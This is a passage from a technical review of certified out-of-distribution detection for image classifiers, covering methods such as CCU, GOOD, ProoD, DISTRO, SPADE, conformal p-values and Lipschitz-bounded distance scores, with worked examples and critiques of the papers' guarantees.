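Low confidence doesn't prove that an input is far from the training data, because the classifier may only be unable to decide between two classes. In Meinke and Hein's tests, 5.3% of CIFAR-10 test images got a confidence below 0.11, so a detector with that threshold would wrongly reject them.

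A theorem about the limit at infinity can't provide this kind of certificate, because it doesn't give a distance beyond which its conclusion holds. The theorem in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) has this limitation. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for OOD inputs. Its score depends on the squares of the embedding's coordinates, while the other scores depend on the coordinates themselves. In a ReLU network, the extra class therefore has the highest score far enough out in almost every direction. They also point out that networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network for each input, have bounded scores. These networks' confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1, though it could still settle at 0.999.

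### Certifying a whole ball

CCU can also limit the confidence throughout a ball of radius R around a point. To do this, Meinke and Hein evaluate each in-distribution component as if its centre were R closer, and each OOD component as if its centre were R farther away. The resulting q is at least as large as the true q anywhere in the ball.

Usually no single input can be in both positions, so the limit is loose. In the two-coordinate example, the confidence around a point at distance 6 from the centre stays below 0.11 within a radius of 2.04, but this method certifies a radius of only 1.07.

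Meinke and Hein used these balls to test other detectors. For each of five data sets, they generated 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M. They then searched each ball for the input that made a detector most confident, using 500 gradient steps from each of 50 starting points. They counted the attack as successful if the confidence exceeded the median for genuine test images.

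Six of the nine other methods failed on every noise image for all five data sets. They included an ensemble, a detector based on distances between embeddings, and outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low confidence on a large set of other images. Outlier exposure had separated unaltered noise from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with a ranking probability of 0.988, but this fell to 0 after the attack. The best of the nine was ACET, which Hein and colleagues had trained against similar attacks. It failed on at most 3.5% of the images but offers no guarantee.

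CCU never failed, but the researchers had chosen the balls so that it couldn't. None of the balls contained a training or test image. The test does show that a detector's success on noise images is weak evidence that it will succeed on other inputs nearby.

The guarantee raised the error rate only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% for an ordinary network to 5.8%. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rose from 23.3% to 25.9%. Without an attack, CCU distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with a ranking probability of 0.942, slightly below the 0.953 of outlier exposure.

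### GOOD: guarantees close to the data

A photograph of a chimpanzee is OOD for a classifier of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but it looks much more like the training images than noise does. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that CCU gives no useful guarantee for such images. Its guarantee also fails for noise if the attacker may change every pixel slightly. CCU's metric gives up to 1,000 times more weight to directions in which training images hardly vary, so a barely visible change can be a large distance under that metric.

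GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) limits the network's confidence when each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each input and each computed value with a range. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, and a ReLU turns this into the range from 0 to 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the difference between any two class scores, and these ranges give an upper limit on the confidence.

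The limit is valid but can be very loose, because interval bound propagation ignores how units depend on one another. If two units always have the same value, between 0 and 0.9, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.9 to 0.9. GOOD therefore includes the limit in the training objective, so that the network learns weights that keep the limit small on a set of OOD images.

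For one chimpanzee image, GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 0.227 for any change of up to 0.01 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure such guarantees across a data set, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute the probability that an in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than the proven upper limit for an OOD image. For a classifier of house numbers tested against CIFAR-100 images, this guaranteed ranking probability was 0.973, even with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

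CIFAR-10 was harder. Training with the limit on all OOD images gave a guaranteed ranking probability of 0.542 against CIFAR-100, but the probability without an attack was only 0.700, compared with 0.924 for outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues suspect that the OOD training images included some from CIFAR-10's own classes, and that training therefore also lowered confidence on in-distribution images. Applying the limit to only the easiest 80% of the OOD images raised the probability without an attack to 0.856 but reduced the guaranteed probability to 0.423.

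GOOD's certificates also provide little information about an input that the detector accepts. If an input's confidence exceeds the limit for the ball around the chimpanzee photograph, the input is not a slightly altered copy of that photograph. It could still be a different OOD image, and the certificate gives no bound on its distance to the training data.

### ProoD: a separate discriminator

Interval bound propagation works best on shallow networks, which limits GOOD's accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained GOOD with a different set of OOD images and got 87.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary deeper network. On CIFAR-100, they couldn't get above 25%.

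Their own method, ProoD, uses two networks. A small discriminator, trained with interval bound propagation, estimates the probability that an input is in distribution, here meaning that it belongs with the training images rather than with the OOD training set. An unrestricted classifier assigns the class. ProoD mixes the classifier's answer with equal probabilities for all classes, as CCU does, but uses the discriminator's estimate instead of a ratio of densities. If the estimate is at most u throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most:

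1/M + u × (M − 1)/M

With ten classes and u = 0.2, for instance, the limit is 0.28, however confident the classifier is. The discriminator's final weights must be negative, which also makes the confidence tend to 1/M far from the data. Like the extra class of Rashid and colleagues, this result does not give a radius beyond which low confidence is guaranteed.

ProoD was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as the ordinary network. Its guaranteed ranking probability against house numbers was 0.533, and the strongest attacks reduced the actual probability to 0.541, so the proven lower bound was nearly exact. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the guaranteed probability was only 0.197.

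### DISTRO: adding a denoiser

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, which places a denoiser before ProoD's classifier. The denoiser adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images. DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator and therefore much the same guarantee.

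The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over several OOD data sets, with each pixel changed by up to 0.01. The last column gives the proven limit on the share of altered OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of genuine images.

| Method | Accuracy | Ranking, no attack | Ranking, attacked | Ranking, guaranteed | Limit on OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
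| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.988 | 0.379 | 0 | 100% |
| GOOD (80%) | 90.1% | 0.931 | 0.781 | 0.575 | 72% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 | 100% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 | 100% |

The last column matters most to an engineer choosing a threshold. At this threshold, ProoD and DISTRO give no guarantee about misses, and GOOD's guarantee still allows a miss rate of almost three in four.

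DISTRO's better ranking under attack is also uncertain, since Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective. When they trained all methods on the same type of network, DISTRO's lead over ProoD shrank, with scores of 0.717 and 0.646. The denoiser clearly helped with small changes to genuine images. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, DISTRO classified 73% of these images correctly, compared with 3% for ProoD.

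Franco and colleagues also propose a certificate for any classifier, based on the average of its output over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation s, this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8/s. For example, with s = 0.12, moving an input by a straight-line distance of 0.03 can raise a confidence of 0.2 to at most 0.4. Estimating the average takes 10,000 noisy copies per image, and the result holds only with high probability.

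However, their reported guarantee of 0.890 for DISTRO under this method is not a worst-case figure, because they apply the limit only to images with an average confidence above 0.5 and give all others a score of 0. An OOD image with an average confidence of 0.45 then counts as fully detected, even though a small change might raise its confidence well above 0.45. They could have computed a valid limit for these images too, because the Lipschitz bound still holds for them.

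### Work from 2026

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) also use noisy copies in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, but they test resistance to attacks and don't derive a limit on the confidence. Their detector, ROSS, takes the median score of the copies and raises it if the scores vary little and the median is already high enough. They report that, under attack, ROSS improves the ranking probability by up to 0.40 over earlier methods. They also test attacks that make genuine images look OOD, which GOOD and ProoD aren't designed to prevent.

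*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers a guarantee for models that answer questions about images. If no attack can move the confidence of any answer by more than γ, then a correct answer that starts more than 2γ above a wrong one will stay above it. With γ = 0.1, for example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 could move to 0.8 and 0.7 but could not change order. No method of reading out confidence in the study met this condition with a γ small enough to be useful. The condition must hold for every input, so a few bad cases are enough to break it, and some methods that failed it could still rank answers better than chance under attack.

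## Rejection thresholds fitted to nearest-neighbour distances

GOOD and ProoD need OOD images for training. A simpler approach uses only familiar data. It measures how far familiar inputs usually lie from their neighbours and rejects any new input that lies unusually far away. Atienza and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test called SPADE (sample-efficient probabilistic detection using extreme value theory), which they claim provably rejects both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. Such a test can control the rate of false alarms, but controlling the rate of misses requires an assumption about the OOD inputs.

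### The detector behind SPADE

SPADE builds on a detector that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. The detector's score is the distance from the test image's embedding to the k-th nearest training embedding. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, so one mislabelled training image has little effect. The usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

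The detector first scales every embedding to length 1, which cut the miss rate on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. In-distribution images tend to have longer embeddings than OOD images, and this difference distorts distances between unscaled embeddings, as Park and colleagues suspected for reliable images.

### Modelling the largest distances

SPADE replaces the single threshold with a statistical model for each class:

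1. Scale each training embedding to length 1.
2. For each training image, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. For each class, keep only the distances above some level t and fit a curve to them.
4. For a new image, let the classifier predict a class, and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training image of that class.
5. Reject the image if this distance exceeds the 1 − τ quantile of the class's curve, where τ is a small number such as 0.05.

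The separate curves matter when some classes are more varied than others. A single threshold could reject every image in a varied class that makes up 4% of the data while keeping the overall false-alarm rate below 5%.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, which Knuth and colleagues used to estimate a Lipschitz constant. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The share of these values that exceed t by more than z is:

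(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the distances have a finite maximum.

Suppose that 10% of a class's distances exceed t = 0.3, and that the fit gives σ = 0.05 and ξ = −0.2. The formula becomes (1 − 4z)⁵, so no distance exceeds 0.55. Half of the distances above t also exceed 0.332, so a threshold of 0.332 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% over the whole class. For a rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 0.487.

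The curve is needed to set the second threshold because, on average, only 0.5 of 5,000 training images would lie beyond it, too few to locate it from the data alone. For a rate of 5%, the curve is unnecessary because the training distances are enough. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts them and takes the one that 5% of them exceed.

Atienza and colleagues fit the curve to the large distances only and use its 1 − τ quantile as the threshold, so τ is the proportion of large distances, rather than of all distances, that should exceed it. In the example, τ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.413, which 5% of the large distances exceed but only 0.5% of all distances do. An engineer who mistook τ for the false-alarm rate would get a tenth of the expected false alarms, and probably more misses.

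The fit treats the distances as independent, but they aren't quite independent. *PRIVET* (2025), which models nearest-neighbour distances to detect leaked training data, points out that distances within one fixed training set depend on each other. For example, if two images are each other's nearest neighbour, the same distance enters the data twice.

### The theorem on adversarial examples

Suppose an attacker alters a training image x\* of class c by an amount ε, and the classifier assigns the altered image x to another class, c′. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the embedding. Let B be SPADE's rejection threshold for class c′, and let A be a distance that separates the embeddings of the two classes with probability 1 − τ. Theorem 1 of Atienza and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − τ, either SPADE rejects x or:

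ε ≥ (A − B) / K

The proof uses the triangle inequality.

1. Let x′ be the k-th nearest training image of class c′ to x. If its embedding is farther than B from that of x, SPADE rejects x.
2. Otherwise, the embeddings of x and x′ are at most B apart. Those of x\* and x are at most Kε apart, so those of x\* and x′ are at most Kε + B apart.
3. The images x\* and x′ belong to different classes, so with probability 1 − τ their embeddings are at least A apart.
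4. Therefore A is at most Kε + B, and rearranging gives the result.

With A = 0.5, B = 0.3 and K = 2, an attacker must alter the image by at least 0.1 to change the class without being rejected.

The third step depends on how one defines A. Atienza and colleagues' formula for A uses the distance between two images drawn at random, one from each class. But x′ isn't a random image, because the search picks it for being close to x. With 5,000 images per class and τ = 0.05, an average of 250 images of the other class are closer than A to a given image, and x′ may well be one of them. Their text instead describes A as a model of the *smallest* distance between the classes. The step is then valid for all pairs at once, but A is smaller, and the theorem gives no guarantee if A falls below B. They acknowledge that A − B may not be positive and check this by experiment.

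### Why a large Lipschitz constant empties the result

The bound shrinks as K grows. If each of ten layers can double distances, the smallest K that these factors alone can guarantee for the whole network is 1,024, and the bound in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.0002. Almost any alteration is larger than that, so the theorem would exclude almost no attacks.

Theorem 2 therefore uses a local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold within a radius r of the training image x\*. The proof is the same, but the result covers only alterations smaller than r. A local constant can be much lower than the global one, which depends on the steepest region anywhere in the input space.

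Atienza and colleagues report local constants for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but not for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The constants range from about 13.9 at a radius of 0.1 to about 16.05 at a radius of 2. For a representative image, the resulting limit on ε is between 0.0016 and 0.0018. Multiplying this limit by the constant gives an A − B of only about 0.025, while two embeddings can be up to 2 apart.

They present this limit as evidence that the theorem is relevant, but it is too small to be useful in practice. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 256 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step alters the image by 0.0039, more than twice the limit. For this image, the theorem therefore rules out no attack that could be stored in an ordinary image file. The theorem also covers only altered training images, while a real attacker would usually start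 from a new image.

### Detection results

The table compares SPADE with the detector of Sun and colleagues and a simple baseline that rejects images on which the classifier has low confidence. All three use a ResNet. The first three columns of numbers give the probability that the detector ranks an OOD image as more unusual than a familiar one. The last gives the share of familiar images that SPADE rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of OOD images. "Near" OOD images resemble the training data more than "far" ones do.

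| Training data | OOD images | Low confidence | k-th neighbour | SPADE | SPADE's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.877 | 0.907 | 0.909 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.801 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.773 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 53% |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | 0.725 | 0.628 | 0.619 | 85% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 61% |
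| ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.853 | 45% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.828 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 25% |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O (far) | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 46% |

SPADE and the plain k-th neighbour distance perform almost equally well, so the extreme-value model adds little to the ranking. On ImageNet it usually makes results slightly worse. Atienza and colleagues suggest this is because each class's model is fitted to 10 to 100 times less data than the single threshold.

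The model did help when they discarded most of the CIFAR-100 training images. SPADE's results stayed stable, while those of the k-th neighbour detector got much worse, especially on near-OOD images. The k-th neighbour detector is also robust when there is far more data. When Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, its average miss rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

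The choice of network mattered more than the choice of detector. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and the threshold set to catch 95% of the photographs of places, SPADE rejected 77% of familiar images with a VGG network, 30% with a ResNet and 0.5% with a vision transformer.

On adversarial examples, SPADE's average ranking probability was 0.861 for CIFAR-10 and 0.845 for CIFAR-100. To catch 95% of these examples, it had to reject more than half of the genuine images. The theorem covers small alterations, but SPADE detected larger ones more easily. Under one standard attack on CIFAR-10, the ranking probability rose from 0.857 for alterations of 0.0001 to 0.925 for alterations of 0.1, perhaps because a tiny alteration often leaves an image's embedding among familiar ones.

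### The miss rate depends on the OOD inputs

Atienza and colleagues write that SPADE rejects inputs from outside the training distribution with probability 1 − τ. Their formal definition counts an input as outside if it lies beyond the threshold, so SPADE rejects such inputs by construction. Their argument doesn't support the claim in the strict sense, where "outside" means that a different process produced the input. The threshold is a quantile of distances between training images, so it determines only how many in-distribution inputs SPADE rejects.

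Suppose the threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs. If out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs have the same distribution of distances as familiar ones, it misses 95% of them. If their distances all exceed the threshold, it misses none. The fitted curve is the same in both cases because it is fitted without OOD inputs.

For the same reason, the curve's value at a given distance isn't the probability that the input is OOD, although Atienza and colleagues call it that. A value of 0.95 means 95% of the distances in the model are smaller. They prove another theorem about OOD inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the detector, but it requires a second model, fitted to the distances of OOD inputs.

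Sun and colleagues found that the miss rate varied widely with the source of the unfamiliar images. With one network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, their detector missed 1.8% of images from one collection of scenes, 2.4% of house numbers, 23% of photographs of places and 39% of CIFAR-100 images. With ImageNet as the training data, the detector missed 16% of textures and 59% of places.

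Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal given the estimated densities, but only for an assumed OOD distribution. A ball whose radius r is the distance to the k-th neighbour contains about k of the n training embeddings, so a small r indicates a high density of familiar data. They assume that OOD embeddings are spread evenly over the regions where this density is low. The probability that an input is familiar then rises with the density, so a threshold on r is the right rule. This assumption fails for the dogs whose embeddings Li and colleagues found among those of cats.

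*Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) uses extreme value theory in a different way that comes closer to a guarantee about misses. It examines the distances from the test input to all training points, rather than comparing one distance with those of familiar inputs. If the input lies in the support of the data, these distances can be arbitrarily small, and in p dimensions the chance that a training point falls within a small distance δ of the input is roughly proportional to δ^p. If the input lies some distance away from the support, every training point is at least that far from it.

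The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a statistic that distinguishes inputs inside the support from inputs separated from it. As the data grow, the statistic tends to zero for separated inputs, while for inputs inside the support the corresponding shape parameter has size 1/p, where p is the number of dimensions. This again relies on the separation assumption from the circle example. It also needs a small p, because with 512 dimensions 1/p is only about 0.002, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

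Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that OOD detection is impossible to learn in several settings, though they note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap, and even under a weaker standard of learning.

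### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, which Srinivasan and colleagues used to limit a robot model's errors, can also set a rejection threshold. It gives an exact limit on false alarms without a model of the tail. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this method in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The engineer sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training and measures the nearest-neighbour distance of each. A test input at distance d then gets the p-value:

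p = (1 + number of held-out distances that are at least d) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects the input if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the n held-out inputs and the test input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the test input's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 distances, so p is at most α with probability at most α.

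With 999 held-out distances and α = 5%, the detector rejects a test input if at most 49 of them are at least as large as the input's own, which puts the input's distance among the 50 largest of 1,000. If there are no ties, the chance of this for an in-distribution input is exactly 50/1,000, or 5%. This false alarm rate holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however poor the embedding, but a useless embedding would also cause the detector to miss a great many out-of-distribution inputs.

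With 999 distances, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, which is too large to support a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. SPADE's curve can be extended to that rate, but the result is then only as accurate as the curve.

The 5% is also an average over many possible held-out sets, but an engineer has only one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises this average as a weak guarantee. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate across such sets. In the example, it is a beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950, so the actual rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets.

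A stricter threshold solves this. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the actual false-alarm rate below α with a chosen probability. In the example, setting the threshold at the 41st largest of the 1,000 distances, instead of the 50th, keeps the rate below 5% with more than 90% probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes a similar correction for benchmark results. The corrected figures are conservative, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

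Combining p-values to test whether a whole batch is free of OOD inputs can produce too many false alarms. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine independent p-values, should raise a false alarm for 5% of clean batches. But these p-values all depend on the same held-out distances, so an unrepresentative held-out set distorts them all together. Bates and colleagues calculate that the false-alarm rate rises to 20.5% for large batches three times the size of the held-out set.

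They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, still works with these p-values. It limits the average share of familiar inputs among those the detector rejects. The limit doesn't apply to the inputs the detector accepts. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) starts from the same combination of procedure and p-values, and names distance-based scores as a typical choice.

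### An early version based on labels

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) combines nearest neighbours with conformal p-values. For each layer of a network, the method finds the k training points whose representations are closest to that of the test input. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours over all layers that have a different label, then compares this count with the counts for held-out inputs to get a p-value. It predicts the label with the highest p-value and reports that value as the prediction's "credibility".

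For example, suppose the method finds ten neighbours in each of four layers, and 6 of the 40 disagree with the best label. If 3% of held-out inputs have at least that much disagreement, the credibility is 0.03.

Papernot and Frosst report in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that average credibility on out-of-distribution inputs was below 10%, while the network's ordinary confidence was between 20% and 50%. In one test, they gave letters from computer fonts to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's confidence was often fairly high, but credibility was low for all the letters.

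Like the neighbourhood consistency score, this count does not depend on how far away the neighbours are. SPADE and the detector of Sun and colleagues avoid this by using the distance itself.

### Calibrating on the inputs to be caught

Conformal prediction can limit misses instead of false alarms if the engineer has examples of what the detector should catch. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) does this. A person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at which each run stopped and later raises an alarm when the robot comes within a distance r of any stored state.

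To choose r, the system measures the distance from each of the N stored states to its nearest neighbour among the others. For a miss rate of at most ε, r is the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 25 stored states and ε = 0.2, r is the 21st smallest distance.

The method doesn't need separate held-out data, which matters when failures are rare. A short argument shows why.

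1. Add the new unsafe state to the N stored ones, and measure each state's distance to its nearest neighbour among the rest. By exchangeability, the new state's distance is at most the k-th smallest of the other N distances with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. Now remove the new state. This can't bring any stored state closer to its nearest neighbour, so the k-th smallest distance stays the same or grows.
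3. The resulting threshold is r, so the new state lies within r of a stored state with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The argument also holds for the distance to the k-th neighbour, which SPADE uses. A plain quantile of the distances within each class could therefore limit SPADE's false alarms, provided that each new image gets the threshold of its true class. In practice SPADE uses the predicted class, so it may reject misclassified in-distribution images more often. Feldman and colleagues also require an embedding that was not fitted to the same data. The network has usually been trained on those images and may place them closer together than new ones, which would make the threshold too strict.

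In a simulation, a quadcopter flew among obstacles that its planner had no information about and crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues stored 25 crash states and set ε to 0.2. They also subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the score, which reduces false alarms without weakening the guarantee. At most 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of flights should crash without a warning. Of 50 test flights that were set to end if an alarm was raised, 4% crashed.

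The guarantee failed when the researchers made the planner avoid the alarm region at all times. The quadcopter then crashed in 36% of flights, even with ε at 0.1. Avoiding the region changed which states the quadcopter visited, so new crash states were no longer exchangeable with the stored ones. Many flights now passed along the edge of the region, where crashes were more likely. A version that kept the original planner until an alarm, and then steered towards earlier safe flights, crashed 6% of the time.

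This approach works for a defined kind of failure that the engineer can sample. It doesn't limit false alarms. It also doesn't extend to out-of-distribution inputs in general, because nobody has a representative sample of every input a model might receive.

### How many accepted inputs are out of distribution

An engineer who relies on a detector needs to know what share of the accepted inputs are OOD. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the share of OOD inputs among all arrivals:

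share of accepted inputs that are OOD = (OOD share × miss rate) / (OOD share × miss rate + familiar share × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Suppose that 10% of inputs are OOD, and that the detector rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs and accepts 40% of OOD inputs, close to the 38.5% average that Sun and colleagues report on ImageNet. Out of 1,000 inputs, the detector accepts 855 of the 900 in-distribution inputs and 40 of the 100 OOD inputs, so about 4.5% of accepted inputs are OOD. It rejects the other 45 in-distribution inputs and 60 OOD inputs, so about 43% of rejections are false alarms.

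The first of these figures is close to the 5% false-alarm rate only by coincidence. If half of 1,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would accept 475 familiar inputs and 200 OOD ones, so about 30% of the accepted inputs would be OOD. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, that share would be 0.4%.

A conformal threshold guarantees only the false-alarm rate, so a detector could meet the guarantee and still miss every out-of-distribution (OOD) input. If 100 of 1,000 inputs were OOD and the false-alarm rate were 5%, such a detector would accept 855 familiar inputs and all 100 OOD ones. OOD inputs would then make up 10.5% of the accepted inputs, compared with 10% without a detector.

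## Distance scores that an attacker can change only by a bounded amount

A conformal threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only for inputs that nobody has tampered with. An attacker can alter an out-of-distribution input so that its nearest-neighbour distance falls below the threshold. But a small alteration can lower the distance only slightly, so a lower threshold can compensate.

### Why distance has Lipschitz constant 1

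Let D(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest point of a fixed set, such as the training set. Take any two inputs x and y.

1. Let a be the point of the set nearest to y, so that the distance from y to a is D(y).
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to a is at most the distance from x to y plus D(y).
3. The point nearest to x is no farther from x than a is, so D(x) is at most the distance from x to y plus D(y).
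4. Swapping x and y gives the same limit in the other direction.

The score D(x) is the distance from x to its nearest training point. By the triangle inequality, D(x) and D(y) differ by at most the distance between x and y, so altering x by ε to get y changes the score by at most ε. Moving x straight towards its nearest training point reaches this limit. The same bound holds for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, because the k training points nearest to y are each at most ε farther from x than from y. If a network with Lipschitz constant K first turns the inputs into embeddings, the score changes by at most K × ε.

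Suppose an engineer wants to accept only inputs within 0.5 of a training point, and an attacker can alter an input by up to 0.1. The engineer sets the detector's threshold to 0.4. If an altered input passes, its original was within 0.5 of a training point. However, the detector will also wrongly reject unaltered inputs at distances between 0.4 and 0.5.

For an embedding with K = 3, the threshold has to drop to 0.2, and with K = 5 only exact copies of training embeddings pass. With the constant of about 14 that weakened SPADE's theorem, the same alteration could move the score by 1.4 out of a possible 2. Scaling embeddings to length 1 can also raise the constant. If the shortest embedding has length 0.1, scaling can stretch distances tenfold.

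The training set must stay fixed, because an attacker who can add a copy of an out-of-distribution input to it reduces that input's distance to zero. The certificate also concerns only the original input's distance from the data, so the point just outside the circle still passes.

### Training a network to measure distance

Finding the nearest neighbour means searching the training set for every new input. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with a network that estimates the distance directly. The method, OCSDF (one-class signed distance function), needs only examples of familiar inputs.

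The signed distance is the distance to the edge of the support, positive inside the support and negative outside. For data spread over the interval from 0 to 1, it is 0.3 at the point 0.3 and −0.2 at the point 1.2. For data on a thin circle, every point of the support is also on its edge, so the signed distance is zero on the circle and negative everywhere else.

The network is built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its weight matrices preserve lengths, and its activation function only sorts numbers within small groups, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, composing such layers is by far the most common way to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant.

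OCSDF learns by separating the data from artificial negative samples. For a score f and a label y, which is 1 for data and −1 for negatives, the loss is:

λ × max(0, m − y × f) − y × f

The first term penalises scores on the wrong side of a small margin m. The second rewards high scores on the data and low scores on the negatives. With m = 0.1 and λ = 10, a data point with a score of 0.3 has a loss of −0.3, and one with a score of −0.2 has a loss of 3.2. An ordinary network could keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger in magnitude, but a network whose slope can't exceed 1 gets the lowest loss when its score rises at exactly that slope from the edge of the data, as the signed distance does.

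### Where the negative samples come from

A random image is almost certainly not a picture of a digit, so it can serve as a negative sample. But random images lie far from the data and reveal little about where the edge is. Béthune and colleagues therefore move them towards the current network's estimate of the edge:

1. Draw a random point, for images from all possible pixel values.
2. Compute the gap between its score and the target score −m, and use the gradient to find the direction in which the score changes fastest.
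3. Take a small step in that direction, and repeat up to about 16 times.
4. Train the network for a few updates on real data and the new negatives, then return to the first step.

A random step size for each point spreads the negatives between their starting positions and the edge. At the largest step size, 16 steps close about 64% of the gap. If the network wrongly gives a high score to some region outside the data, negatives that land there will push the score down in the next round. Some negatives may also land among the real data, but the researchers assume that real examples are much more frequent there and outweigh them.

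The main theorem is that if the negatives fill all the space around the data except for a gap of width 2m, the function with the lowest expected loss equals the signed distance plus m on both the data and the negatives. The theorem is stated for any positive λ, but the proof assumes that the best function never violates the margin, which is not always true.

For example, suppose the data fill the interval from 0 to 1 and m is 0.01. Suppose also that 99% of the negatives lie between 1.02 and 2, and 1% between −1 and −0.02. With λ = 10, the signed distance plus m has a loss of −0.76. The function 1.01 − x has a lower loss, −0.84, although it gives its highest scores to the negatives below 0. With λ = 100, the signed distance plus m has the lower loss. A thinly sampled region outside the data can therefore get high scores even after perfect training.

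### What the constant proves about the learned score

The limit on the slope holds even if training goes badly. If the network gives an input a score of −0.3, an attacker must alter the input by at least 0.3 to make the score positive. Brau and colleagues explain that this lower bound equals the distance to the network's own decision boundary if the slope is exactly 1, and underestimates it if the slope is smaller.

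A low score also proves that an input is far from the training data. If every training point scores at least 0.05 and a new input scores −0.4, the input is at least 0.45 from every training point. A high score does not prove that an input is close, since a network that returns 1 for every input also satisfies the limit on the slope. Certifying that an input is close still requires a search or a further assumption.

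Béthune and colleagues use the slope limit to compute a certified ranking probability, the probability that a familiar input scores higher than an anomaly when an attacker may alter both. If a familiar input scores 0.3 and an anomaly −0.1, an attacker with a budget of 0.14 can close at most 0.28 of the gap of 0.4, so the order is safe. With a budget of 0.28, it isn't. (Their printed formula shifts the scores in the wrong direction, but the reported figures fall with the budget, as they should.)

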